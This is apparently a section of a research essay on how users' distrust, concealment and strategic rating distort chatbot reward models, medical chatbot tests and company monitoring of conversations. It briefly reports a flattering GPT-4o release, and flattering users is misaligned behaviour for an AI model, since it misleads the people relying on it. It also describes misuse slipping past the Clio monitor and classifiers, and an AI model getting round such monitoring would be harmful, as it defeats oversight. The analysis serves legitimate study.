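People who don't want to train an AI can also choose not to contribute. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes a study of Unsplash, a website where photographers share free pictures. In 2020, the site released a dataset of 25,000 images for training commercial AI systems. Before the release, photographers whose work was in the dataset behaved similarly to a comparison group whose work was not. Afterwards, the photographers in the dataset uploaded about 40% fewer new images and were more likely to leave the site.

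Several details suggest that the photographers were protecting their interests, although the researchers did not ask them about their motives. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, and uploads fell more steeply after image generators became widely available in August 2022. Photographers in the dataset were also three times as likely to join the site's paid service, which doesn't allow AI training. Their Instagram activity did not change significantly, so they had not simply lost interest in sharing pictures or moved their work there.

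This study comes closer to distrust than the ultimatum game, because a professional photographer has good reason to expect an image generator to compete with them. But it was not a randomised experiment, and photographers in the dataset may have differed from the others in ways that mattered only later. The people who reacted most were also those whose contributions a developer would probably want most. The researchers estimate that the release reduced the variety of new images by around 4% over three years. A chatbot user who stops giving ratings has much less at stake than a professional photographer, so the 40% figure is not a good estimate for chatbot users.

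### What a direct test would vary

The ultimatum game and music player experiments varied what people knew and what they stood to gain, but not how much they distrusted the system or its maker. They show that many people will change their behaviour to influence an algorithm, and distrust might make this more or less common. Someone who distrusts a company might give it misleading ratings, or might answer carelessly because they think it ignores ratings.

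To test this directly, researchers could ask people to rate the same pairs of chatbot answers for the same pay, and randomly vary whether they read that the company collecting the ratings had kept or broken its promises about users' data. The researchers would need to check that this changed what people expected the company to do with their ratings, but not how competent they thought the chatbot was. Otherwise, lower ratings could reflect honest doubts about the answers.

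The researchers would also have to vary whether the ratings would train the chatbot. If distrust causes steering, the company's reputation should affect ratings more when people expect them to be used for training. If reputation affects ratings equally in both cases, people are probably reacting to the company in another way, such as by marking down anything it makes. A separate comparison of named and anonymous ratings could detect fear of exposure.

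Measuring honesty requires something to compare the answers with. Participants could rate some of the pairs before reading anything about the company, which would give a baseline for each person. To measure withholding, researchers could ask for information they already have, such as how participants did on an earlier task. Participants should also be able to skip questions or leave without losing pay, so that the most distrustful can abstain as they would in ordinary life.

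Such an experiment would need about 240 people in each of four groups, one for each combination of two company reputations and two uses of the ratings. Researchers would then have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if expecting to train the chatbot increased the effect of the company's reputation by 0.36 standard deviations, the size of the effect in Treiman's first experiment from 2023.

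## What concealed facts and false ratings do to a preference model

A chatbot's reward model combines many people's choices into one score, and the effect of a change in users' behaviour on the chatbot depends on how the model does this. The mathematics of that step is well understood, so we can work out how withholding, abstaining and steering would affect the score.

### From choices to scores

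Many reward models use a formula called the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It gives each answer a score, u, and assumes that people usually choose the answer with the higher score, but less reliably when the scores are close:

chance of preferring A to B = e^u(A) ÷ (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, people choose A half the time. If A is one point ahead, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is three points ahead, 95%. Developers see the choices but not the scores, so training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

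The formula treats all the raters as one slightly inconsistent person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ask what happens when raters differ for reasons that the reward model can't see. They call such reasons hidden context. Examples include who the rater is and which instructions they were following. They prove that the learned scores then rank answers by Borda count, a measure that takes its name from a voting rule:

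Borda count of A = the chance that a rater prefers A to another answer, averaged over all the answers

The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. Put roughly, training settles on scores at which each answer's predicted average win rate matches its rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers that raters preferred more often get higher scores.

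A Borda count reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how much they gain from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of them from high-income families. Raters say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of users are low-income students who each gain 10 from the information, and that everyone else loses 0.1 in wasted time. Including it would benefit users by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.92. But even when everyone rates honestly, 80% of raters prefer an answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

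Collecting more comparisons wouldn't necessarily help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always work out an answer's average benefit from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another. Someone who would lose 20 points from an answer and someone who would lose one point both choose the other answer.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, are a little more optimistic because they assume that each person chooses less consistently when less is at stake. Inconsistency then gives some information, though limited, about how strongly people feel. If people would pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, the paper's results imply that no method with one comparison per user can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average benefit. Ordinary reward-model training can do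 much worse, particularly when developers also limit how far it can move the chatbot from its earlier behaviour.

Some kinds of distrust would do little harm to comparisons between two answers. If a person thinks less of everything a company makes, both answers lose the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one answer, so the effect doesn't cancel out.

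Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found a similar pattern on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes calling both answers bad averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to rising standards. Distrust of a particular company can't explain it, because voters didn't know whose models they were judging. But if people's general attitude to AI soured, thumbs ratings would probably similarly suffer more than comparisons.

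### When users withhold a fact

A reward model takes the conversation as input along with the answer, so it can account for anything the user has typed. If a user withholds a fact that affects which answer is better for them, that fact becomes hidden context.

Suppose 100 users ask how to treat a headache, and 20 of them have a condition that makes answer A harmful. Answer A is worth −20 to each of those 20 and +1 to each of the other 80. Answer B, a milder suggestion, is worth 0 to everyone. All 100 rate honestly, choosing the answer that is better for them.

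If all 20 mention their condition, the reward model can learn to prefer B for them and A for everyone else. If 8 of the 20 leave it out, their conversations look like those of healthy users, and the model pools their ratings with those of the 80. Of these 88 people, 80 prefer A, so the model scores A 2.3 points higher than B. But A's average value to the 88 is (80 × 1 − 8 × 20) ÷ 88 = −0.91, so the chatbot learns to give them A even though B is better for them on average.

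| Number who conceal | Users who look healthy | Share of them who prefer A | Average value of A to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100% | +1.00 |
| 2 | 82 | 98% | +0.49 |
| 4 | 84 | 95% | 0.00 |
| 8 | 88 | 91% | −0.91 |
| 20 | 100 | 80% | −3.20 |

A becomes the worse choice once more than 4 of the 20 (20%) conceal their condition. At 4, the total harm (4 × 20) equals the total benefit (80 × 1). The ratings barely reflect this, because 80% of raters still prefer A even if all 20 conceal their condition.

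The threshold depends on how severe the harm is. If A's harm to each affected person were 4 points instead of 20, all 20 would have to conceal their condition before A's average value fell to zero. Concealment therefore matters most when an answer helps many people slightly and hurts a few badly, as recommending a drug with a dangerous interaction might. A concealment rate above 20% is plausible for some facts. More than half of US service members with a recent mental health diagnosis did not report having had care on their pre-deployment form, though some may have misunderstood the question.

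The example also assumes that the eight people who conceal their condition choose B, which may be optimistic. They might choose A because they don't realise until weeks later that it is bad for them, or because they want to appear healthy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than usual where the text suggested that a user had adopted false beliefs because of the chatbot, which is a reason to doubt that people always mark down answers that harm them.

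Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something absent from the model's input divides the raters. The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When trained on each half separately, one version of the method attributed 89% and 77% of the variation in scores to the visible text. On the combined data, that fell to 53%, a sign that the model was missing something important.

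A developer can then judge an answer by the low end of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data rated the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the best cautious version. The cautious version was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers (66.2% against 68.2%).

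In the headache example, such a model might detect that 9% of apparently healthy users reject A, but it couldn't tell whether A would make them ill or they just disliked its tone. A developer who always sided with a dissatisfied minority would let small groups with extreme preferences decide, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. If the eight people didn't rate the answers, the model would have no disagreement to detect.

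Trying to filter out bad raters could make the problem worse. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes judging the quality of users' ratings by whether the users prefer answers from a model known to be better. If that model tended to give answer A, the eight people would look like poor judges and their ratings would count for less.

### When distrustful users rarely rate

Abstaining can change which answer wins even if every rating is honest. Suppose that 70% of users trust the company and prefer A to B 60% of the time, while the other 30% distrust it and prefer A only 20% of the time. If everyone rates equally often, A's share is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%, and B gets the higher score. If distrustful users rate a quarter as often as the others, A's share becomes:

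(0.7 × 0.6 + 0.075 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 + 0.075) = 56%

The chatbot therefore learns to give A, although users as a whole slightly prefer B. In this example, A wins whenever distrustful users rate less than about 78% as often as the others. A smaller gap in rating frequency is enough because the overall preference for B is slight.

Careless rating by the same people would have a similar effect. If distrustful users rated as often as everyone else but clicked at random, A's share would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57%. If all users were equally likely to click at random, the split would move closer to 50%, but B would still get the majority.

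A developer who knew which users were distrustful could count each of their ratings four times and recover the correct 48%. Companies rarely know this, and weighting by group fails if people's decision to rate also depends on what they think of the answer, as it probably does. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes that about 7% of satisfied users typically rate an answer and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. Under those assumptions, if 80% of users were satisfied, 5.6% of all users would give a thumbs-up and 3.5% a thumbs-down, so only 62% of the ratings would be positive.

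Now suppose dissatisfied users lose faith in the company and complain less, until they rate answers no more often than satisfied users do. The share of positive ratings would rise from 62% to 80%, and the company might think its chatbot had improved. A lack of feedback doesn't show that people dislike an answer, either. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this point about signals such as copying text, since a satisfied user may have no need to copy the answer.

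Users of some products rarely rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a coding assistant whose users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. When rates are this low, a small absolute difference can skew the data badly. If 1% of trusting users and 0.25% of distrustful users rated an answer, the difference would be only 0.75 percentage points, but trusting users would be four times as likely to rate it, the same ratio as in the example.

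People have reasons besides distrust for not giving feedback. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues examined 40 products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. They also asked 13 eBay users to try a prototype feedback tool. Some doubted that anyone would read their comments or fix the problem, which is low trust rather than distrust. People who fear exposure have another reason not to rate answers, because a rating can let a company use the conversation even if the user has opted out of training.

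Ratings may also miss some of the most serious problems. When Frik and colleagues gave participants scenarios such as receiving a potentially harmful answer, some at first skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for another way to report it. A company that trained on thumbs ratings but kept reports in a separate system might therefore get less training feedback on dangerous answers than on dull ones.

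Testing a new model on users may not reveal the error if the test relies on the same kind of feedback. Before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI ran small A/B tests that measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results looked good, and the company went ahead even though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

### When raters steer

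Borda counts can reward people for lying. Suppose that 100 raters compare every pair of three answers. 51 of them like A best, then B, then C, and the other 49 like B best, then A, then C. If all are honest, A beats B with 51% of the votes and C with 100%, for an average of 75.5%. B averages 74.5%, so A wins. If three of B's supporters falsely mark C above A, but still vote honestly between A and B, A's average falls to 74% and B wins.

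*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately and then combine them. Its example has two raters and two features of an answer, say detail and warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on each, and answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. If both are honest, A is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so training picks A.

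The rater who wants detail can benefit more by pretending to dislike warmth. If they claim to dislike it as strongly as they like detail, A appears to be worth nothing to them and its total falls to 0.5, so training picks B. The dishonest rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

The proof that one rater can almost arbitrarily degrade the result uses a more extreme case. The honest raters have mild preferences that together weigh no more than one person's full-strength preference. The strategic rater claims a full-strength preference for a feature that benefits nobody. Training then picks an answer with this feature that is almost worthless to everyone. The strategic rater gains a tiny amount, while everyone else loses nearly all the benefit they could have had.

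This proof concerns a research method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which adds up the raters' estimated preferences. It doesn't apply directly to an ordinary reward model, which doesn't estimate each rater's preferences separately. But the Borda example shows that raters can gain by lying there too.

A method is strategyproof if a rater can never gain by lying, whatever the other raters do. The paper proves that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can yield as little as 1/k of the highest achievable average benefit to the raters. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all like the same second choice nearly as much as their favourite. The second choice would bring a total benefit of nearly 10, while any one rater's favourite would bring little more than 1.

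A strategyproof method, under which no voter can gain by lying, can't reliably choose the outcome with the highest total benefit. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, if such a method uses no randomness and can produce three or more outcomes, one fixed voter must decide everything. That voter would pick their own favourite, for a total benefit of about 1, a tenth of what was possible. Choosing the voter at random would give the same total.

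*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies strategyproof rules, under which no one can gain by misreporting. These include letting a randomly chosen voter decide and voting on each issue separately. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses a weaker guarantee, which only limits how much people can gain by misreporting.

### Using the median

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also accepts a weaker guarantee. Its method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

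1. Estimate from each rater's choices how much weight they give to each feature of an answer.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, find the median weight across raters, allowing for every plausible combination of weights.
4. Train the chatbot to behave in the way that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The median is less sensitive to exaggeration than the average. If five raters give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the average and the median are 3. If the last rater claims a weight of 100 instead, the average rises to 22 but the median is still 3.

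The method's guarantees require that an answer's value to a rater be the sum of the values of known features, and that the developer be able to adjust each feature independently. The second condition would fail if, for example, making an answer more cautious also made it longer. The raters must also represent the population, and each must compare a wide enough variety of answers. If these conditions hold, the limit on what a rater can gain by lying halves each time the number of comparisons they supply quadruples.

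The method's data requirement would be hard to meet with feedback from ordinary users. One part of its possible error grows with the number of raters, so if the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. In the coding assistant study, users averaged about 97 turns and rated 0.6% of them, which is less than one rating per user. Paid annotators could supply enough data, but they have less reason to fear that their answers will expose their private lives.

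Using the median would also not help the people who concealed their condition in the headache example. Among the 88 users who look healthy, A's median value is +1, although its average is −0.91. The method's guarantee relies on the median approaching the average as more raters take part, which doesn't happen when preferences are this lopsided.

Ordinary distrustful users differ from those in these worst cases in what they know and want. To exploit a method fully, a rater would need to know how it combines ratings and have some idea of what other raters prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", and few chatbot users are likely to understand it. Treiman's participants gave up money to train a fairer AI, but they only had to reject offers they disliked.

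Most people who hide an illness from a chatbot aren't trying to change the model. One person's omission has almost no effect on it, but many people can bias it by leaving out the same fact for the same reason. A strategyproof method wouldn't stop them, because it only removes the incentive to misreport in order to influence the model.

### Trust and ratings in real data

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured users' distrust together with the ratings that train a chatbot. The bias is therefore derived from theory rather than measured, and its size in the worked examples comes from invented numbers. Several studies are relevant to the assumptions behind those examples.

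One assumption is that distrustful people prefer different answers. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), 148 students ranked three kinds of chatbot they might ask for personal advice. Students with more trust in AI leaned towards a warm, friend-like chatbot, while those with less trust favoured a standard one such as ChatGPT. If the less trusting students also rated answers less often, training on those ratings could make a chatbot friendlier than its users want. But the students ranked types of chatbot, not answers, and their rankings weren't used to train anything.

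Ratings also vary with how much people use AI. In a US sample described in *CompanionSim* (2026), frequent AI users rated chatbots as more likeable and trusted them more. This suggests that a company that hears mainly from heavy users would get overly favourable ratings. The finding doesn't show that distrust lowers ratings, because trust was itself one of the ratings and the researchers hadn't measured it beforehand.

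*Bias in the Loop* (2025) measured annotators' attitudes to AI in a survey before they checked labels suggested by an AI. Those with more negative attitudes changed more labels, sometimes wrongly, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer of the AI's errors. If such people abstained, a developer would lose some of its most careful checkers. However, more than half of the annotators skipped the survey, and they were about as accurate as those who liked AI, so we can't assume that people who don't respond are distrustful. The task also had correct answers, unlike many preference ratings.

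A person's trust may also change over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to check whether changes in raters' state while they work distort their ratings. A loss of trust after a news story could be one such change, but the paper treats the distortion as a possibility to test.

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings from a real product but did not measure users' trust. Among rated conversations, the share with at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether this was because users had become more comfortable revealing their vulnerability or because different people had started giving ratings. Conversations with this potential also received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. If people who readily defer to a chatbot rate more often than people who distrust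 it, these ratings would exaggerate how much users as a whole like the chatbot's behaviour in such conversations.

Researchers could test part of this cheaply by adding a question to a preference study. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people to evaluate 28 models and grouped the participants by location, age, ethnicity and politics, but not by trust in AI. If a study like this asked participants how much they trust AI companies before they rated anything, it would show whether distrustful people prefer different answers. It wouldn't show how often they abstain from rating in ordinary use, because participants are paid to take part. To measure that, a company would have to put the same question to a random sample of its users, including those who never press the rating buttons.

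## Tests of medical chatbots when users leave things out

Researchers can count how many more mistakes a medical chatbot makes when a fact is missing, because doctors can often agree on what is wrong with a patient, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. Most of the researchers' evidence comes from people who didn't know what to mention, or from software simulating patients, so it relates to distrust only indirectly.

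### People with a script and nothing to hide

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios as if they had fallen ill at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

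The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full text of a scenario. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in less than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

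Missing information explains only part of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5%. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so about 26 of the 60 or so percentage points were lost because the models didn't mention one. The other 34 were lost afterwards, when people didn't pick out the right suggestion. Missing facts don't explain all of the 26 points either, because some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and the models sometimes misread what people told them.

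Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Nine of those 16 users never mentioned any more symptoms.

Most of these omissions probably happened because participants didn't know which facts mattered, or didn't want to type more for a fee of £2.25. Each scenario included irrelevant details, which they had to separate from the relevant ones. They had almost no reason to withhold anything, since the symptoms belonged to an invented patient and nothing they typed could affect their own care or jobs. One user did seem to hold something back on purpose, but only to test the model's suggestions.

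Real patients disclose a fact only if they realise it matters and are willing to share it. If 70% realise it matters and 80% of those are willing, 56% disclose it (0.7 × 0.8). Distrust would therefore widen the gap that Bean and colleagues found. In this example, it lowers disclosure by 14 percentage points, from 70% to 56%, rather than by 20, because some of the unwilling patients would not have thought to mention the fact anyway.

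The experiment took place in 2024, and no one appears to have repeated it with people using newer models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but are unsure whether people using them would do any better.

### What a missing fact costs

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Dialogue That Heals*, measured how much a diagnosis depends on what the patient reveals. GPT-5 made the right diagnosis in 85.2% of cases when it was given the patient's full profile, but in 40.4% when it was given only the main complaint.

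Suppose, similarly, that a chatbot is right 90% of the time when a user mentions a key fact and 40% of the time when they don't. If 60% of the people with that fact disclose it, then for those people:

accuracy in use = 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

The chatbot would be right 90% of the time in a test where everyone disclosed the fact. Its accuracy falls by 5 percentage points for every 10-point drop in the disclosure rate, so it would be right 85% of the time in a group where 90% disclose the fact, and 65% of the time where only half do.

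This loss would look much smaller in an average over all users. If one user in ten has such a fact, and the chatbot is right 90% of the time for everyone else, its overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%. The calculation also assumes that people who conceal the fact are as easy to diagnose as those who disclose it. If the sickest people conceal the most, the true loss is probably larger.

### Where tests get their patients

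The simplest tests give a chatbot a complete written case, as if the user had disclosed everything. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. Half of the cases included findings such as laboratory results and vital signs, and adding these raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most people at home don't have this information, so a score based on these cases would overstate the service's accuracy for ordinary users even if they were completely candid.

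Some versions added a remark that played the symptoms down or up, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark, compared with 3.3% without one, though nearly all the shifted recommendations stayed within the range doctors considered safe. Users who play down their own symptoms might have a larger effect, because they could also leave out facts that contradict what they say.

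Other tests use a language model to play the patient, so researchers can run thousands of conversations cheaply. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing as one of the most common problems with these simulated patients. The simulator PatientSim includes distrustful characters who hesitate to share information, but according to *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), its patients often give enough detail for a diagnosis, which real patients frequently fail to do.

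Simulated patients are also too much alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients generated by 17 models with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less, and on most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. A person who admits to sleeping badly but denies having suicidal thoughts would not fit that pattern.

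Both faults can make a chatbot look better than it is. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the share who named a relevant condition rose to 60.7%. The simulated participants' results on a scenario also did not predict how well people had done on it. The same thing happens outside medicine. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer service agents succeeded with up to 77.8% of simulated customers but only 63.6% of human ones.

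Developers also use simulated patients to train medical chatbots. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes practice conversations in which simulated users may leave facts out of their first message, and the chatbot asks for what is missing. The simulator sets how much a user discloses in that first message, but not in later replies. A chatbot trained this way may learn to question people who forgot something, but not people who don't want to answer.

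Tests with real patients avoid these problems but depend on who volunteers. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE questioned patients by text before their appointments at a Boston clinic. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, 140 eligible patients agreed to take part, and 100 completed a chat. Many others were ineligible, so these figures don't give a refusal rate. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who also saw a doctor.

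People with something to hide were less likely to be among those 98. The researchers excluded anyone with a mental health complaint or a known pregnancy. A doctor watched every chat by screen sharing, and the clinician due to see the patient received the transcript. The researchers also removed two patients whose concerns, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health, emerged only during the chat. The clinic's records gave a different reason for each visit. Those patients may not have been concealing anything when they booked, but they would have been worth keeping in a study of candour.

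Unusually open volunteers can inflate a chatbot's score considerably. If, in the earlier example, 90% of volunteers and 60% of ordinary users disclosed the key fact, the chatbot would be right 85% of the time in the test and 70% in use.

### Simulated patients who conceal

Some researchers now instruct simulated patients to be difficult. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, question simulated patients in 85 cases. An older version of Claude played all the patients, following scripts for how to behave. The table shows the five models' average diagnostic accuracy.

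| Patient's behaviour | Average accuracy | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8% | – |
| Reluctant | 76.0% | 2.8 |
| Withholding facts | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| In denial about the illness | 68.5% | 10.3 |
| Withholding and in denial | 60.0% | 18.8 |
| Fabricating | 56.5% | 22.4 |

In one case, a patient with haemophilia, a disorder that stops blood from clotting properly, hid their bruising, swollen joints and family history. The models attributed the bleeding only to a tooth extraction, which was reasonable given the information the patient had shared.

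The drop caused by withholding was statistically significant for only two of the five models, but it may understate the effect of determined concealment. The scripted patient with vertigo hid nine of 15 facts but revealed them if the model asked directly, explained why the question mattered and offered reassurance. A user worried about a court case may be harder to persuade, because a chatbot can't truthfully promise that nobody will ever obtain the conversation.

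False answers did more than twice as much damage as missing ones, which matters because distrustful people may distort the truth as well as withhold it. However, some of the patients who gave false answers invented symptoms that pointed to a different disease. Someone hiding drug use has no reason to do that, so an ordinary cover story would probably do less harm.

The patients in these scripts also had no real interests to protect. *MedConceal* (2026) gives simulated patients hidden concerns, including mistrust, shame and fear of stigma, based on real patient-clinician exchanges on Reddit. Even so, simulated patients can only show how a chatbot performs with a given amount of concealment, not how much real users conceal.

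### Asking for the missing fact

A chatbot can make up for some omissions by asking questions. Gong and colleagues let four leading models question simulated patients for up to ten rounds before GPT-5 made the diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 40.4% with the main complaint alone to between 66% and 69%, which closed about 60% of the gap to accuracy with the full profile, even though the models uncovered less than 40% of the relevant facts. But the simulated patients generally answered what they were asked, giving up to three facts at a time.

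Luo and colleagues conclude that thorough questioning recovers facts that patients withhold but can't correct false statements. Their evidence that it recovers withheld facts is mixed. When patients withheld facts, the two models that questioned them longest lost 8.3 and 11.7 points of accuracy, and the two that questioned them most briefly lost 9.4 and 14.1.

A chatbot must also ask the right question. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in July 2026. One simulated patient reported vomiting and possible food poisoning but didn't mention having diabetes and skipping insulin, which can be fatal. When the patient answered only the questions asked, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations. When the researchers told the models to start with the questions most likely to change the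 urgency, it came up in none of three. The models did better with a patient whose sore leg might have been a blood clot: a recent long car journey came up in all six conversations. These are far too few conversations to estimate a rate, but they show that current models can miss a decisive fact even when the patient would have shared it if asked.

Users don't always answer a chatbot's questions. In one round of interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some missed the questions in the long replies or thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then displayed the questions separately from the advice and tested the new version on 130 people. Participants answered its questions much more often and found it more helpful than a standard chatbot, which asked no questions in 90% of its first replies.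 But the researchers measured satisfaction rather than accuracy. They also excluded mental health questions and recruited people who had a health question they were willing to discuss with an AI.

A user who is hiding something may lie when asked about it directly. In the earlier example, 40% of the people with a key fact don't mention it. If questions persuade half of them to disclose it, the chatbot's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. But if the other half falsely deny it, the chatbot may rule out the correct diagnosis. If its accuracy for them dropped from 40% to 20%, overall accuracy would be 76%. Asking would still help, but less than it would in a test with cooperative patients.

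### Advising safely without it

A chatbot could also give advice that is safe no matter what the user leaves out. Hua and colleagues found that the models' final advice was usually cautious. Even without special instructions, the models corrected eight of nine dangerous plans, such as going to sleep despite signs of a diabetic emergency. But nine of 12 first replies recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions, so a patient who stopped reading there would have missed the later warnings.

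Chatbots may not be cautious even when they have all the facts. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. However, 28 of those errors came from a single asthma scenario, and it missed none of four textbook emergencies, such as a stroke. The test made it choose one of four levels of urgency, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that a test's format affects how often a system appears to fail.

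Making chatbots more cautious also has drawbacks. In one set of results from *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies but judged the urgency correctly in only 45.5% of all cases, and tended to recommend care that was too urgent. Telling everyone to see a doctor does little for people who turned to a chatbot because they didn't want to tell a doctor. In the headache example, giving everyone the milder answer would protect the people who concealed their condition, but the 80 healthy users would lose the treatment that works better for them.

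## What monitoring of real conversations misses

Simulated patients conceal only what they are scripted to conceal, but people who use a released chatbot have real secrets. By monitoring their conversations, a company can find harms that no tester thought of, but it can miss the people in most danger if they stay away, leave out the important facts or delete the chat afterwards.

### How companies study conversations

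Companies use classifiers, models that sort text into categories chosen in advance, such as messages that mention suicide. A classifier finds only what its designers thought to look for. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns that nobody had anticipated, by summarising conversations and describing groups of similar ones. Tamkin and colleagues describe several privacy safeguards in Clio. The model that writes the summaries and descriptions has instructions to leave out private details, software discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains private information.

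Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats, and it reconstructed their known categories with 94% accuracy. Every invented chat contains its assigned subject, so this test measures how well Clio describes what users type, but not how much they leave out. The researchers acknowledge that Clio can miss misuse when users disguise their intentions, and that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

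Discarding small groups of chats protects privacy, but it makes concealment more damaging. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum size. Suppose 80 users have the same rare problem and each has one chat in which they could mention it. With that minimum, analysts would see the group if 70% of the users mentioned the problem (56 chats), but not if 60% did (48 chats).

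Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the privacy check when it uses Clio to look for violations of its rules. It can then trace results to individual accounts, although only a few authorised staff may see them. This makes the small groups visible again, but it is also the kind of monitoring that distrustful users fear.

Even when people hide nothing, classifiers make mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers and found that the classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They had also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV or were discussing monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

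Other companies have since published similar research. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes a sample of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations a month from July 2024 to December 2025. Software removed personal details and a model classified the messages, so no researcher read them. The sample excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who had opted out of training or gave their age as under 18. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reports only figures that cover more than 200 users.

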